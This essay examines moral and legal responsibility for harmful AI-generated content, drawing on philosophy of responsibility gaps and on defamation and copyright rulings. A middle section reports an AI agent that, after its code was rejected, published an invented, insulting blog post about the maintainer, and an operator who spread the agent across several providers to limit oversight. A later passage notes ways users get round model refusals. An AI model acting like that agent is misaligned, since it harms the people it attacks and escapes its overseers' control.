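# Who Is Responsible for Synthetic Content That No One in Particular Wrote

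## How can content have no particular author?

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that comes wholly or largely from a generative AI model. Some of it harms people, for example by accusing them of things they never did or showing them in places they have never been. The law on such harm, and most moral thinking about it, developed around human speakers and writers. But synthetic content usually passes through several people or companies before it reaches the public, and sometimes none of them composed the harmful part or even wanted it. Who is responsible in those cases is a question for defamation law and platform regulation as much as for moral philosophy.

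### From prompt to audience

The chain has five roles. The prompt writer gives the model the instruction that produces the content. The model provider is the company that develops the model or offers it to the public. The uploader is the first person to post the content. An amplifier is an account that passes it on to a large audience, and the host is the service that stores and displays what its users supply, such as a social network. One person often fills two roles by writing a prompt and posting the result. Software can also act as an amplifier. Most platforms run a recommender system, which chooses the posts each user sees and can bring a post to a large audience even if no popular account shares it.

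In a hypothetical case, a town councillor resigns, and an anonymous user asks a chatbot for "a news-style post on why a councillor resigned". The model has no information about her reasons, but its answer reads like a local news item and includes her full name and a false claim that prosecutors have charged her with taking bribes. A stranger posts a screenshot of the text. An account with two million followers reposts the screenshot with the words "big if true", and the platform's recommender system shows it to people who follow neither account.

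Everyone in this chain could truthfully deny writing that the councillor took bribes. The user asked for a news item and never mentioned a crime. Nobody at the model provider has heard of the councillor. The stranger copied a picture, the owner of the big account added three words, and the platform's staff saw none of it.

### Animator, author, principal

People delivered words that others had written long before chatbots existed. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the everyday word "speaker" covers three different roles. The animator is whoever physically produces the words, the "sounding box" in use. The author is "someone who has selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and their wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". Goffman called the combination of the three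 the production format of an utterance.

In ordinary conversation one person is animator, author and principal, so nobody notices the difference. In one of Goffman's exceptions, a clerk reads a deposition aloud in court. The clerk animates it, while the witness remains its author and principal. In another, a simultaneous interpreter voices a speech to which the original speaker is committed and which a speechwriter may have written. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, analyzes a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband Don said. Ann is the animator and Don the author, and her retelling makes Don answer for the remark. Quoting someone in conversation therefore tends to hold whoever first came up with the words accountable for them.

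In all of these cases the roles are separate but a person still fills each one, unlike in the councillor case. Its animators are easy to find, because the stranger's account posted the words publicly and the big account reposted them. The author is harder to identify. A model selected the words, in the mechanical sense that its calculations produced this sentence and not another. It is much more doubtful that the model selected any sentiments, and Goffman had a person in mind. There seems to be no principal, because the quotations trace back to a program's output and nobody at that source is committed to the claim that the councillor took bribes.

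The post exists at the prompt writer's request, but that makes the prompt writer its principal only in some cases. The users who asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, for sexualised images of real people wanted what they got, and the position was theirs even though a model drew the pictures. The idea fits the councillor's case badly, because the anonymous user wanted an explanation and took no view on what it should be. That user may well have been careless in asking for news about something the model could not know, but being careless is different from having said what the post said.

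Goffman noticed that hedges such as "I think" or "I hope" distance a speaker from a claim, though some part of the speaker still stands fully behind the hedged sentence. The amplifier who writes "big if true" does not assert that the charge is true, but does assert, without any hedge, that it is worth two million people's attention. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend Goffman's three roles from speech to all human action. The extension suits social media well, because pressing a share button is an act with an animator and a principal, whoever composed the thing shared.

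### Who caused it, who is to blame, who must pay

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about causes, about blame or about money, and the three can have different answers.

Whether a party caused a harm is a question of fact. In the simplest sense, a party is a cause if the harm would not have happened without what that party did. This test is too broad to determine who is responsible on its own, because nearly everyone in the councillor case meets it, as do the engineers who trained the model.

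Blame is a judgement on someone's conduct. It normally requires a fault, such as malice or a failure to check, and a person can cause harm without being at fault. Payment depends on a rule about who must cover the loss, which can include people whom nobody blames. For example, an employer who did everything right may still have to compensate a customer for a worker's mistake. People whom nearly everybody blames may also avoid paying, if a statute protects them or they have vanished.

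*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI accountability, draws on interviews with 27 AI professionals. One of them, a computer science professor, compared AI to a dog. The victim of a dog bite sues the owner, not the dog. The dog causes the injury and the owner pays for it, but whether the owner is also to blame depends on things the comparison leaves out, such as whether the dog had bitten before.

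People often mix these questions together when they judge chatbots. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied Character.AI, where users design chatbot characters for others to talk to. It found no clear agreement among users on whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting is responsible for unwanted output. It also reviews earlier findings. Users of a customer-service bot may blame the company that deployed it. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong in public, some of the blame shifted from the company to the bot or to the users who had provoked it. People who dislike what a platform recommends blame "the algorithm" more than its owner. These findings don't show who is to blame, but they suggest that the way an incident is framed strongly affects whom people blame.

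Courts sort conduct by standards of fault. A person acts with intent if they are trying to cause the harm. A person acts with knowledge if they are aware of the relevant fact, such as that a statement is false, whatever their aim. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. Strict liability requires no fault, so whoever the rule covers must pay, however careful they were.

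US defamation law uses several of these standards. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson write that a plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement of fact, its publication to a third party, fault, and damages. Fault can range from negligence, through reckless disregard for the truth, to knowledge that the statement was false. Funk and Anderson point out that these requirements presume an identifiable human speaker, and that an algorithm cannot form the necessary state of mind. A court therefore has to look for fault in a person or company connected to the algorithm.

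In the councillor case, who is responsible depends on the standard. Nobody meant to hurt her, and on the first day nobody knew that the charge was false, so no one is responsible under a standard of intent or knowledge. That changes once she complains to the platform and the big account, because if they leave the post up, they do so after hearing her side. Several parties might be negligent even before she complains. The stranger posted an accusation of crime without checking it, and the big account's "if true" comes close to admitting that it didn't check either. Perhaps the provider was negligent too, if it released a model that fills gaps with invented facts about real people. Under strict liability, intent, knowledge and care don't matter, and the only question is which party should be liable.

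### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The councillor's chain begins with a person who asked for a particular text, but in February 2026 a real attack appeared that, on the best available evidence, nobody had asked for.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project was struggling with a flood of poor AI-written contributions and had begun to require a human who could show that they understood any new code. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up some of the library's code. The account belonged to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, and the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then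 published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, with his name in the title. In the post, it called him prejudiced and insecure, claimed that he feared for his value as a programmer, and presented invented details as fact.

A second post from the agent, *Two Hours of War* (2026), logs how this happened. The agent searched Shambaugh's record on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that he had made similar speed improvements, one of them smaller than the one he had turned down. It then accused him of hypocrisy in what the log calls a "scathing blog post", published the post through GitHub's free web hosting, and linked to it under the closed request. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again.

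The attack had some success. In a follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the original thread.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days, and Shambaugh published the statement in *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site,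 the operator denies commissioning the post or reading it before it went up, and has apologised.

The closest thing to a prompt was a personality file, which OpenClaw calls the agent's soul document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to "stand down", to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It did not mention attacking anyone. Even this file may not have a single author, because OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed.

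It is unclear how far to believe the operator. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence is the activity record in *Forensics and More Fallout*, which shows the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a human wrote the attack, but it is much weaker evidence against a short instruction from the operator. The operator could have messaged the agent throughout, and the only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh's odds are one man's estimate, and he was the target, though he also discusses at some length the evidence against the explanation he favours.

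If the operator's account is true, the operator did not intend to harm Shambaugh and did not know about the post beforehand. There is a stronger case for negligence, because the operator gave a program a combative personality and a public blog, told it not to ask before replying to people, and left it running for six days after the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues read the case more pessimistically, as an example of "constitutive AI unaccountability", an arrangement of people, systems and institutions in which nobody can be held to account, however hard anyone tries. They list OpenClaw's developers, the model providers, the plug-in writers, the platforms and the individual operators, all linked by a software licence that disclaims liability, and observe that the public could see only the agent. Their reading seems right about that first week, but it is less convincing as a claim that nobody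 *could* be held to account. By their own description, the operator set up the agent and could have prevented what it did, so someone was responsible all along and the difficulty was identifying that person. A rule tying each agent to a registered owner, which Shambaugh wants, would have solved much of this problem.

An American appeals court has since faced the same problem in a different area of law. The judges held that under the federal hacking statute a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer, but this leaves open which person that is (Masnick, 2026, *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might*). The White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts say US law may not cover rogue agents at all (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

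Another case in Shambaugh's story went better. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and printed quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up, so nobody at the site had composed them either. But the site had published them under its own name, so readers knew whom to blame. It admitted the error, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement.

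## Is anyone to blame when nobody meant the result?

Blame does not always require intent. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message didn't mean to, but few people would excuse the driver for that reason. Philosophers have traditionally looked for control and knowledge instead. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for an act only if they could decide freely whether to do it and had an alternative. Under the knowledge condition, they must also have known the relevant facts. Aristotle excused people for things they did under force or through ignorance.

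Most accounts relax the knowledge condition, because ignorance can be a person's own fault. A nurse who gives an injection without reading the label may not know it is the wrong drug, but should. So a person can be to blame if they had control and either knew or should have known the risk. Much of the dispute over AI is about what people should know, and how much control they need to be blamed, when they build or use a machine whose exact behaviour nobody can predict.

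### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In his account, an ordinary machine's operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do and so transfers control from the maker to the operator. For a candle, the manual is just common knowledge. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns their house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails for learning machines because neither the maker nor the operator knows what the machine will do. One of his examples is an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic and one day keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and money is lost.

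The argument has six premises:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers of learning machines lose control over them. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large mass of numbers, and nobody can read its behaviour off them.
3. What the machine does depends more and more on what it meets in use, which its makers can neither predict nor control.
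4. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, so they are part of how it works.
5. Often no human can supervise the machine, because it has more information than its operator or works too fast.
6. Society cannot do without such machines.

Matthias concluded that no human is responsible for some harms, and that blaming the maker or the operator for them would be unjust. He thought society could avoid this gap in responsibility only by giving up the machines, which he considered unrealistic.

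Blame plausibly requires control and knowledge. But Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and strict liability requires neither.

Matthias is right that makers lose control of at least the details. No engineer chose the sentence about bribes, and none could have found it by inspecting the model. But the provider did control what kinds of question the chatbot would answer, and could have trained it to admit that it did not know why a particular person had resigned. Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators running within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But such statistics do seem to help. A bottling company that knows one bottle in ten thousand will explode can be to blame for selling the bottles, even though it can't name the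 customer who will be hurt.

The premise about learning in use fits the councillor's case poorly. Matthias had in mind machines such as a Mars rover that builds its own record of the terrain after landing. A typical chatbot finishes its training before the public uses it, and this one received only a short request for a news item, which any provider could expect.

Mistakes do seem unavoidable. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that even the best prompt only raises the probability that a language model will answer accurately. But nobody had to publish this mistake, and the false charge had done the councillor little damage while it was on a single user's screen.

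The argument fails most clearly on supervision. Matthias's example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no pathologist to check it. The stranger and the owner of the big account had the whole text in front of them, and they needed no expertise to see that it accused a named woman of a crime without giving a source. Only the recommender system made decisions too quickly and in too great a number for a person to review each one. The operator of MJ Rathbun could also have read the agent's posts, but told it not to ask.

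Society may need language models, but it doesn't follow that it needs models that make up criminal charges, or people who repost those charges. So several people may be to blame for the councillor's injury even if nobody is to blame for the chatbot's choice of words. A real responsibility gap needs a case with fewer human decisions. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted.

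### The problem of many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before machine learning. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, poor testing, a confusing interface and too much trust in the software, and they involved different people. A 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart treats the problem as a gap in how responsibility is distributed within a group.

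Matthias's makers have lost control of the machine, while Thompson's officials each have part of the control. One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine that a single person did everything. If one official had drafted, approved and carried out a disastrous policy, that official would plainly be to blame. But one person who designed, sold and ran the adaptive elevator still could not have foreseen the executive's wait.

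The councillor's case is a problem of many hands. If one person had released a model knowing that it invented facts, asked it why a real person had resigned, posted the answer unchecked and recommended it to two million people, that person would have no excuse. But an official who sees only one paragraph of a policy can honestly say that they couldn't see the harm. Engineers at the provider may be able to say the same. The uploader and the amplifier can't, because each of them saw the finished accusation.

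The two problems can also occur together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a car whose driver relies on an automated system from one company, digital components from a second and machine learning from a third. Data from other drivers keep changing how the car behaves, and public agencies set the standards, manage the traffic and license the drivers. After a crash, each party may have a legitimate excuse. In their view, bureaucracies and corporations already created gaps in blame, and AI creates new versions of them. AI also adds opacity, which makes it harder for any one person to meet the usual conditions for blame: intention, foresight and control.

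### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but people still blame the driver for choosing to drink, knowing what that could lead to. Philosophers call this tracing, and many critics of Matthias apply it to AI. The provider had no control over the sentence about the councillor, but it chose to release a tool that it knew would invent facts about real people. It could foresee that the tool would harm people like her, even if it could not foresee that she would be one of them.

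Tracing works only if the earlier choice was itself a fault, as drunk driving always is. Releasing a useful but imperfect tool may not be a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that compares AI with bridges. Some bridges collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that society should accept the same for AI if the technology reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it has to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for a learning system is the point in dispute.

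They have a point, though it doesn't bring back Matthias's responsibility gap. In the councillor's case, it moves the argument to answerable questions about whether the provider had measured how often its model invents crimes when asked about named people, what it did with the result, and what it told users.

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent and propose looking instead for "control gaps", where an agent exercises less control than it morally should have. They also propose a second-order duty of moral control, which concerns the control itself. This fits the operator of MJ Rathbun well, whose failing was to give up control that was easy to keep, before anyone at matplotlib had turned the agent down.

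### No gap, several gaps, or too much responsibility

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* he treats responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to technology. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the core of Tigard's argument in two cases. If responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to a human, there is no gap because someone can be held responsible. If it can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, there is still no gap because the demand to blame someone was mistaken.

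The part of this argument about traceable humans is hard to fault, and it covers most of the councillor's case. The other part proves less than it seems to, because the victim may still have a claim on someone even if nobody deserves blame. The councillor could reasonably want an explanation, a correction and an assurance that it won't happen again, even from people who had done nothing wrong.

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, builds a theory on claims of this kind and concludes, contrary to Matthias, that AI produces too much responsibility. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but he would be callous to shrug and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person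 has it, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Under this test the provider, the stranger and the owner of the big account all owe the councillor an answer, and the involvement of the others doesn't excuse any of them. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". The case of the anonymous user is less certain. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the usual risks of what they are doing, but someone who asks a question in private and publishes nothing could dispute that.

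Kiener admits that having so many responsible people creates a dilemma, because nobody can demand answers from hundreds of contributors and picking out a few would be arbitrary. The arbitrariness is less of a worry online, where some contributors are far better placed than others to correct the record. Germani and Spitale spread responsibility over developers, institutions, users and societies, and hold each actor responsible for the kind of influence it had. They add that spreading responsibility this way neither dilutes it nor makes the shares equal.

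Kiener also thinks that a fair practice of answering might leave little need for blame, except where it uncovers a fault. That may be true of the lorry driver, but it is harder to accept for someone who amplified the post, learns that the accusation is false, and leaves the post up.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated four different gaps as one. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own part in what happened, like a doctor who can't give a patient the reasons behind an AI-assisted diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists when public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when the people who design and use a system don't see their duty to prevent damage, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

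The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. Even if the provider pays the councillor generously, she still doesn't know why the chatbot accused her of taking bribes, and perhaps nobody can tell her. Blaming the owner of the big account would not change how the provider tests its next model. Public accountability is barely an issue in her case unless a government body repeats the story. A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher describes, also lists a compensation gap, where nobody pays for the harm. That gap belongs with the others because the people who are to blame often aren't the people who pay.

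Danaher himself argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having when people face tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and every option involves some wrong, as when doctors have too few ventilators for their patients. People who make such choices carry guilt and often blame that they don't deserve. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this relieves humans only if they don't then insist on finding somebody to blame.

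The obvious objection is that whoever decided to use the machine is responsible for the result. Danaher discusses a version from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in which managers who let software allocate a hospital's budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is painful, just as two parties may be right to appoint an arbitrator whatever the arbitrator decides. Another worry is "agency laundering", in which people hide their own part in a harm behind an algorithm. The standard example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its systems after advertisers were able to target antisemitic audiences. Danaher answers that people should have to show openly that a choice is tragic before they delegate it.

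Inventing a crime for the councillor resolved no conflict of duties, so this argument does not help the provider. It could help the host, which has to weigh the public's interest in hearing a serious accusation that might be true against the harm to her if it is false. Making such decisions all day does human moderators some harm. But the host would have to be confident that its software was reliable, which Danaher makes a condition of delegating.

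The term "responsibility gap" may itself be the problem, because it has so many meanings. Veluwenkamp proposed in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) to replace it with two narrower terms, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by the names, Shambaugh's story contains an example of each. There was a problem of knowledge, because for six days nobody outside knew who was responsible for the agent, and one of control, because the agent could publish anything while its operator wasn't watching.

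### Little credit, full blame

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people who use AI to write are more easily blamed than praised. Carelessness is normally enough for blame, even without any intention to do harm, while credit takes effort, talent or some sacrifice. A person who types one line and publishes the result has shown little of these, so they deserve little credit if the text is good. If it is false and hurts someone, the ease of producing it does not excuse them. Julian Koplin, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford press release (2023) that people should be held accountable for the accuracy of the AI-generated text they use.

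The asymmetry is easier to understand because someone who skims a text and posts it has made almost no effort, which both reduces the credit they deserve and makes them careless. A writer who checks every claim in a chatbot's draft but is misled by a source that anyone would have trusted has not been careless, and so may deserve no blame for the error. The argument covers only people who put the text to use. It applies to the stranger who posted the screenshot, but to the anonymous user only if that user passed the text on.

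In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people judge this way. They gave 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post without AI, used a standard language model, or used a model personalised with Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

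Participants gave Robin less credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) Blame did not fall significantly anywhere, and British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using the standard model and 13 points more for using the personalised one. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the personalised model restored most of the lost credit, presumably because people saw Robin's earlier work in the result. In China it restored less than half, and the gain was not statistically significant.

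This is decent evidence that "the AI wrote it" does not work as an excuse. It is weaker evidence for the asymmetry, because people rated credit and blame on separate scales, and 60 points of credit may not equal 60 points of blame. Robin also skims the post in every version, including the handwritten one, so the experiment doesn't test how taking real care affects the blame an AI user gets. The experiment also measures how people assign blame, which may not match what anyone deserves.

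### Can a company or a model be to blame?

Robin is one person, but the provider in the councillor's case is a company with many employees, each of whom may have a good excuse. The company itself could still be to blame if it can act and judge as a single agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). Their starting point is that a group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a committee of three will release a model only if it is accurate enough about real people and its safety filter is good enough.

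| Member | Accurate enough? | Filter good enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two conditions separately, both pass and the model is released, although two of the three members, B and C, believe it should not be. The decision belongs to the committee and its procedure in a way that it doesn't belong to B or C.

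List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the options and get evidence about them, and has the control needed to choose between them. A large AI company seems to meet all three conditions when it decides whether to release a model. It may also know more than any one employee. One team may know that the model invents facts, and another may know that people use it to look up their neighbours. It is reasonable to expect the company to combine what the two teams know.

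Sceptics reply that a corporation has no feelings and can't suffer for what it did, or that blaming it lets individual managers avoid responsibility. List and Pettit answer the second objection by holding individuals responsible as well as the corporation, so the people who designed the procedure or carried out the decision still answer for their own part.

However, the user, the provider, the stranger, the big account and the host never deliberated or decided anything together, so they don't form a group agent that anyone could blame. Luciano Floridi designed his theory of distributed responsibility for networks like this one, and it doesn't require a shared intention.

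The model itself is still a candidate for blame. Danaher reports that List has suggested treating some AI systems much like group agents, with a form of moral and legal responsibility of their own, and Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) examines how people can and cannot hold machines responsible. There is some precedent for this, since companies are held responsible and they aren't human either. But a company can pay damages, dismiss a manager and change its rules, and courts can force it to. The councillor's chatbot owns nothing and can't retrain itself, so if she blamed it, the provider would still have to do whatever the blame called for.

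Scientific journals have already faced a similar question. Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare language models with the four criteria for authorship that medical journals use. A model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the analysis and by drafting the text. It can't give approval in the intended sense or be accountable for the accuracy of the work. *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list language models as authors for this reason, so the humans who sign a paper are responsible for every sentence in it, including any that a model wrote.

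## When does a prompt make its writer responsible?

Unlike a scientist who signs a paper, a prompt writer never formally accepts responsibility for the text, and the prompt may contain the whole of a harmful claim or no part of it. The user in the councillor's case could have typed several different things:

| Prompt | What the writer supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a news item saying that prosecutors have charged this councillor with taking bribes" | The accusation | The wording |
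| "Explain the corruption that forced this councillor to resign" | A suspicion | A specific crime and a criminal charge |
| "A news-style post on why a councillor resigned" | A question | The whole accusation |
| "Run a local news blog and build its audience" | A goal and permission to publish | The topic, the accusation and the decision to post it |

The writer of a prompt contributes less of the harmful content further down the table. Their responsibility doesn't decrease all the way down, because a person who starts an agent also lets the agent decide whether to publish.

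### Asking for the falsehood

Someone who asks a model for an accusation controls everything that matters about the result, because they choose the victim and the crime and know what the text will claim before they read it. A human typist given the same request would have produced much the same text.

If they then publish the text as fact, they can be held liable for defamation with little legal difficulty. Because the councillor held public office, in the United States she would have to show that they knew the charge was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A person who made the charge up knew it was false, and the prompt, which chatbots usually record, is good evidence of that. Without publication there is no defamation, and the writer may have done nothing wrong. A teacher, for example, might want a fake news item to teach students how to spot one.

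Models sometimes refuse such requests, and people find ways around the refusal. Germani and Spitale list several, including telling the model to impersonate a journalist or an official and presenting the request as hypothetical. Even polite wording makes models more likely to write disinformation. A person who needed several attempts and a false pretext can hardly claim to be surprised by the result.

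### Leading questions

A leading question contains part of its own answer. One of Germani and Spitale's examples is a request for an "objective analysis demonstrating why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion". They argue that models tend to accept the user's framing and return it in a more persuasive form. So a person who asks about "the corruption" controls the direction of the answer but not its details, and can foresee that it will probably confirm the suspicion.

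Germani and Spitale call it epistemic deception to present such an answer as objective, even if the user doesn't mean to deceive. That seems too strong for someone who never noticed their own assumption. Carelessness is a better word, though it is serious carelessness, because the user mistakes a reflection of their own suspicion for independent evidence. The law may be more lenient. Under the American defamation standard for public officials, a publisher is reckless only if they had serious doubts about the truth of a claim, so a user who sincerely believed in the corruption might escape liability.

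The Beijing Internet Court has decided a case in which the prompt was between a leading question and an innocent one. The defendant had posted a health video about a livestreaming host who had recently died. It claimed that the host used pills and alcohol to keep going, streamed for 15 hours a day and passed off antidepressants as throat sweets, and that the host's "team" pressed for more streaming when a doctor ordered rest. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation and asked for an apology and 30,000 yuan.

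The defendant replied that an AI had written the script, and submitted a screen recording to prove it. According to the Beijing Internet Court's report of the case, *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026), the recording showed the defendant asking the AI for a voice-over script about the host's death from illness that would encourage viewers to look after their health. The defendant then asked it to add material from online coverage. The AI searched several platforms and revised the script, which the defendant recorded without changes. The defendant argued that the claims therefore had a basis in published reports.

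As the court describes them, neither request mentioned the agency. The court still found the defendant liable, because anyone who uses generative AI to make and publish a video has a duty to check it. The defendant had not cited sources or checked whether they were reliable, and could not prove that the host streamed for 15 hours a day or that the team had ignored a doctor. The agency had the host under contract, so "the team" meant the agency, and several commenters had criticised the agency. The court ordered an apology on the defendant's account and some compensation, and the judgment is in force.

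The court published its report on 31 March 2026. In July, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) added that the defendant had failed to label the video as AI-generated, which Chinese rules have required since September 2025. The headline is broader than the ruling, because this defendant both wrote the prompt and posted the video, and the court based the duty to check on publishing. The court did not decide what duties a user has if they ask a question and never post the answer, and it did not clear the AI's provider, which was not a party to the case. An American court might also have reached a different result, because the agency would normally have had to prove that the claims were false, whereas in Beijing the defendant lost for lack of proof that they were true.

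### Innocent questions

A user who asks why a councillor resigned controls only the topic of the answer. They might foresee that the answer will contain something false, but not that it will include a made-up crime. If they read the answer and don't share it, they haven't defamed anyone.

In the councillor's case, however, a stranger had a screenshot, so the user may well have sent it to someone. One reader is enough in defamation law, so a user who sent it is in much the same position as the Beijing defendant, who did harm by passing on the answer rather than by asking the question.

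In a copyright case, the Munich Regional Court held the provider responsible for a chatbot's answer. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce largely word for word. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that the user creates the output and is responsible for it. The court rejected this on 11 November 2025. Its press release, as translated in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, states that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this." The court reasoned that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for their design and for what they had memorised, so the models had largely determined the output.

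In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the legal test was who had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). According to the judgment's headnotes, a user can take over this control by provoking an output, but not with simple prompts. The prompts in this case were simple. According to the judgment, GEMA's lawyers asked for the lyrics of a named song, then for its chorus or first verse. In some tests they used a customised chatbot, with web search switched off, whose instructions described it as an expert able to reproduce lyrics correctly and completely.

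A second ruling from the same court suggests that a user has to do a great deal to take over responsibility for an output. On 31 July 2026 it held the music generator Suno liable for outputs that copied six songs, although GEMA's side had typed in the title, the original lyrics and the musical style, and had entered some prompts more than 100 times. Suno argued that such refined prompts made GEMA the cause of the copying. The court called them simple and open-ended, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The prompts were full of copyrighted words, but the case was about the music, and they specified only words and a style. Even a long, detailed prompt can therefore leave out the part of the output that does the harm.

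The Munich and Beijing rulings are compatible for a similar reason. GEMA sued over lyrics that ChatGPT gave to the person asking, while the agency sued over what a person told the public. Someone who posted ChatGPT's version online could still be liable for posting it.

Neither Munich ruling is final, and OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026. The rulings are also a poor guide to cases about false accusations. GEMA's claim closest to the councillor's complaint was that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, and the court dismissed it.

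### Copying that users can't avoid

American copyright law generally imposes strict liability for infringement, so a user who unknowingly publishes a copied passage can be liable. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, argues that this may sometimes be unjust, because users have no general way to tell whether an output infringes. A user who pastes in a text and tells the model to print it is plainly at fault, but Cohen wants to protect users who did nothing to cause the copying.

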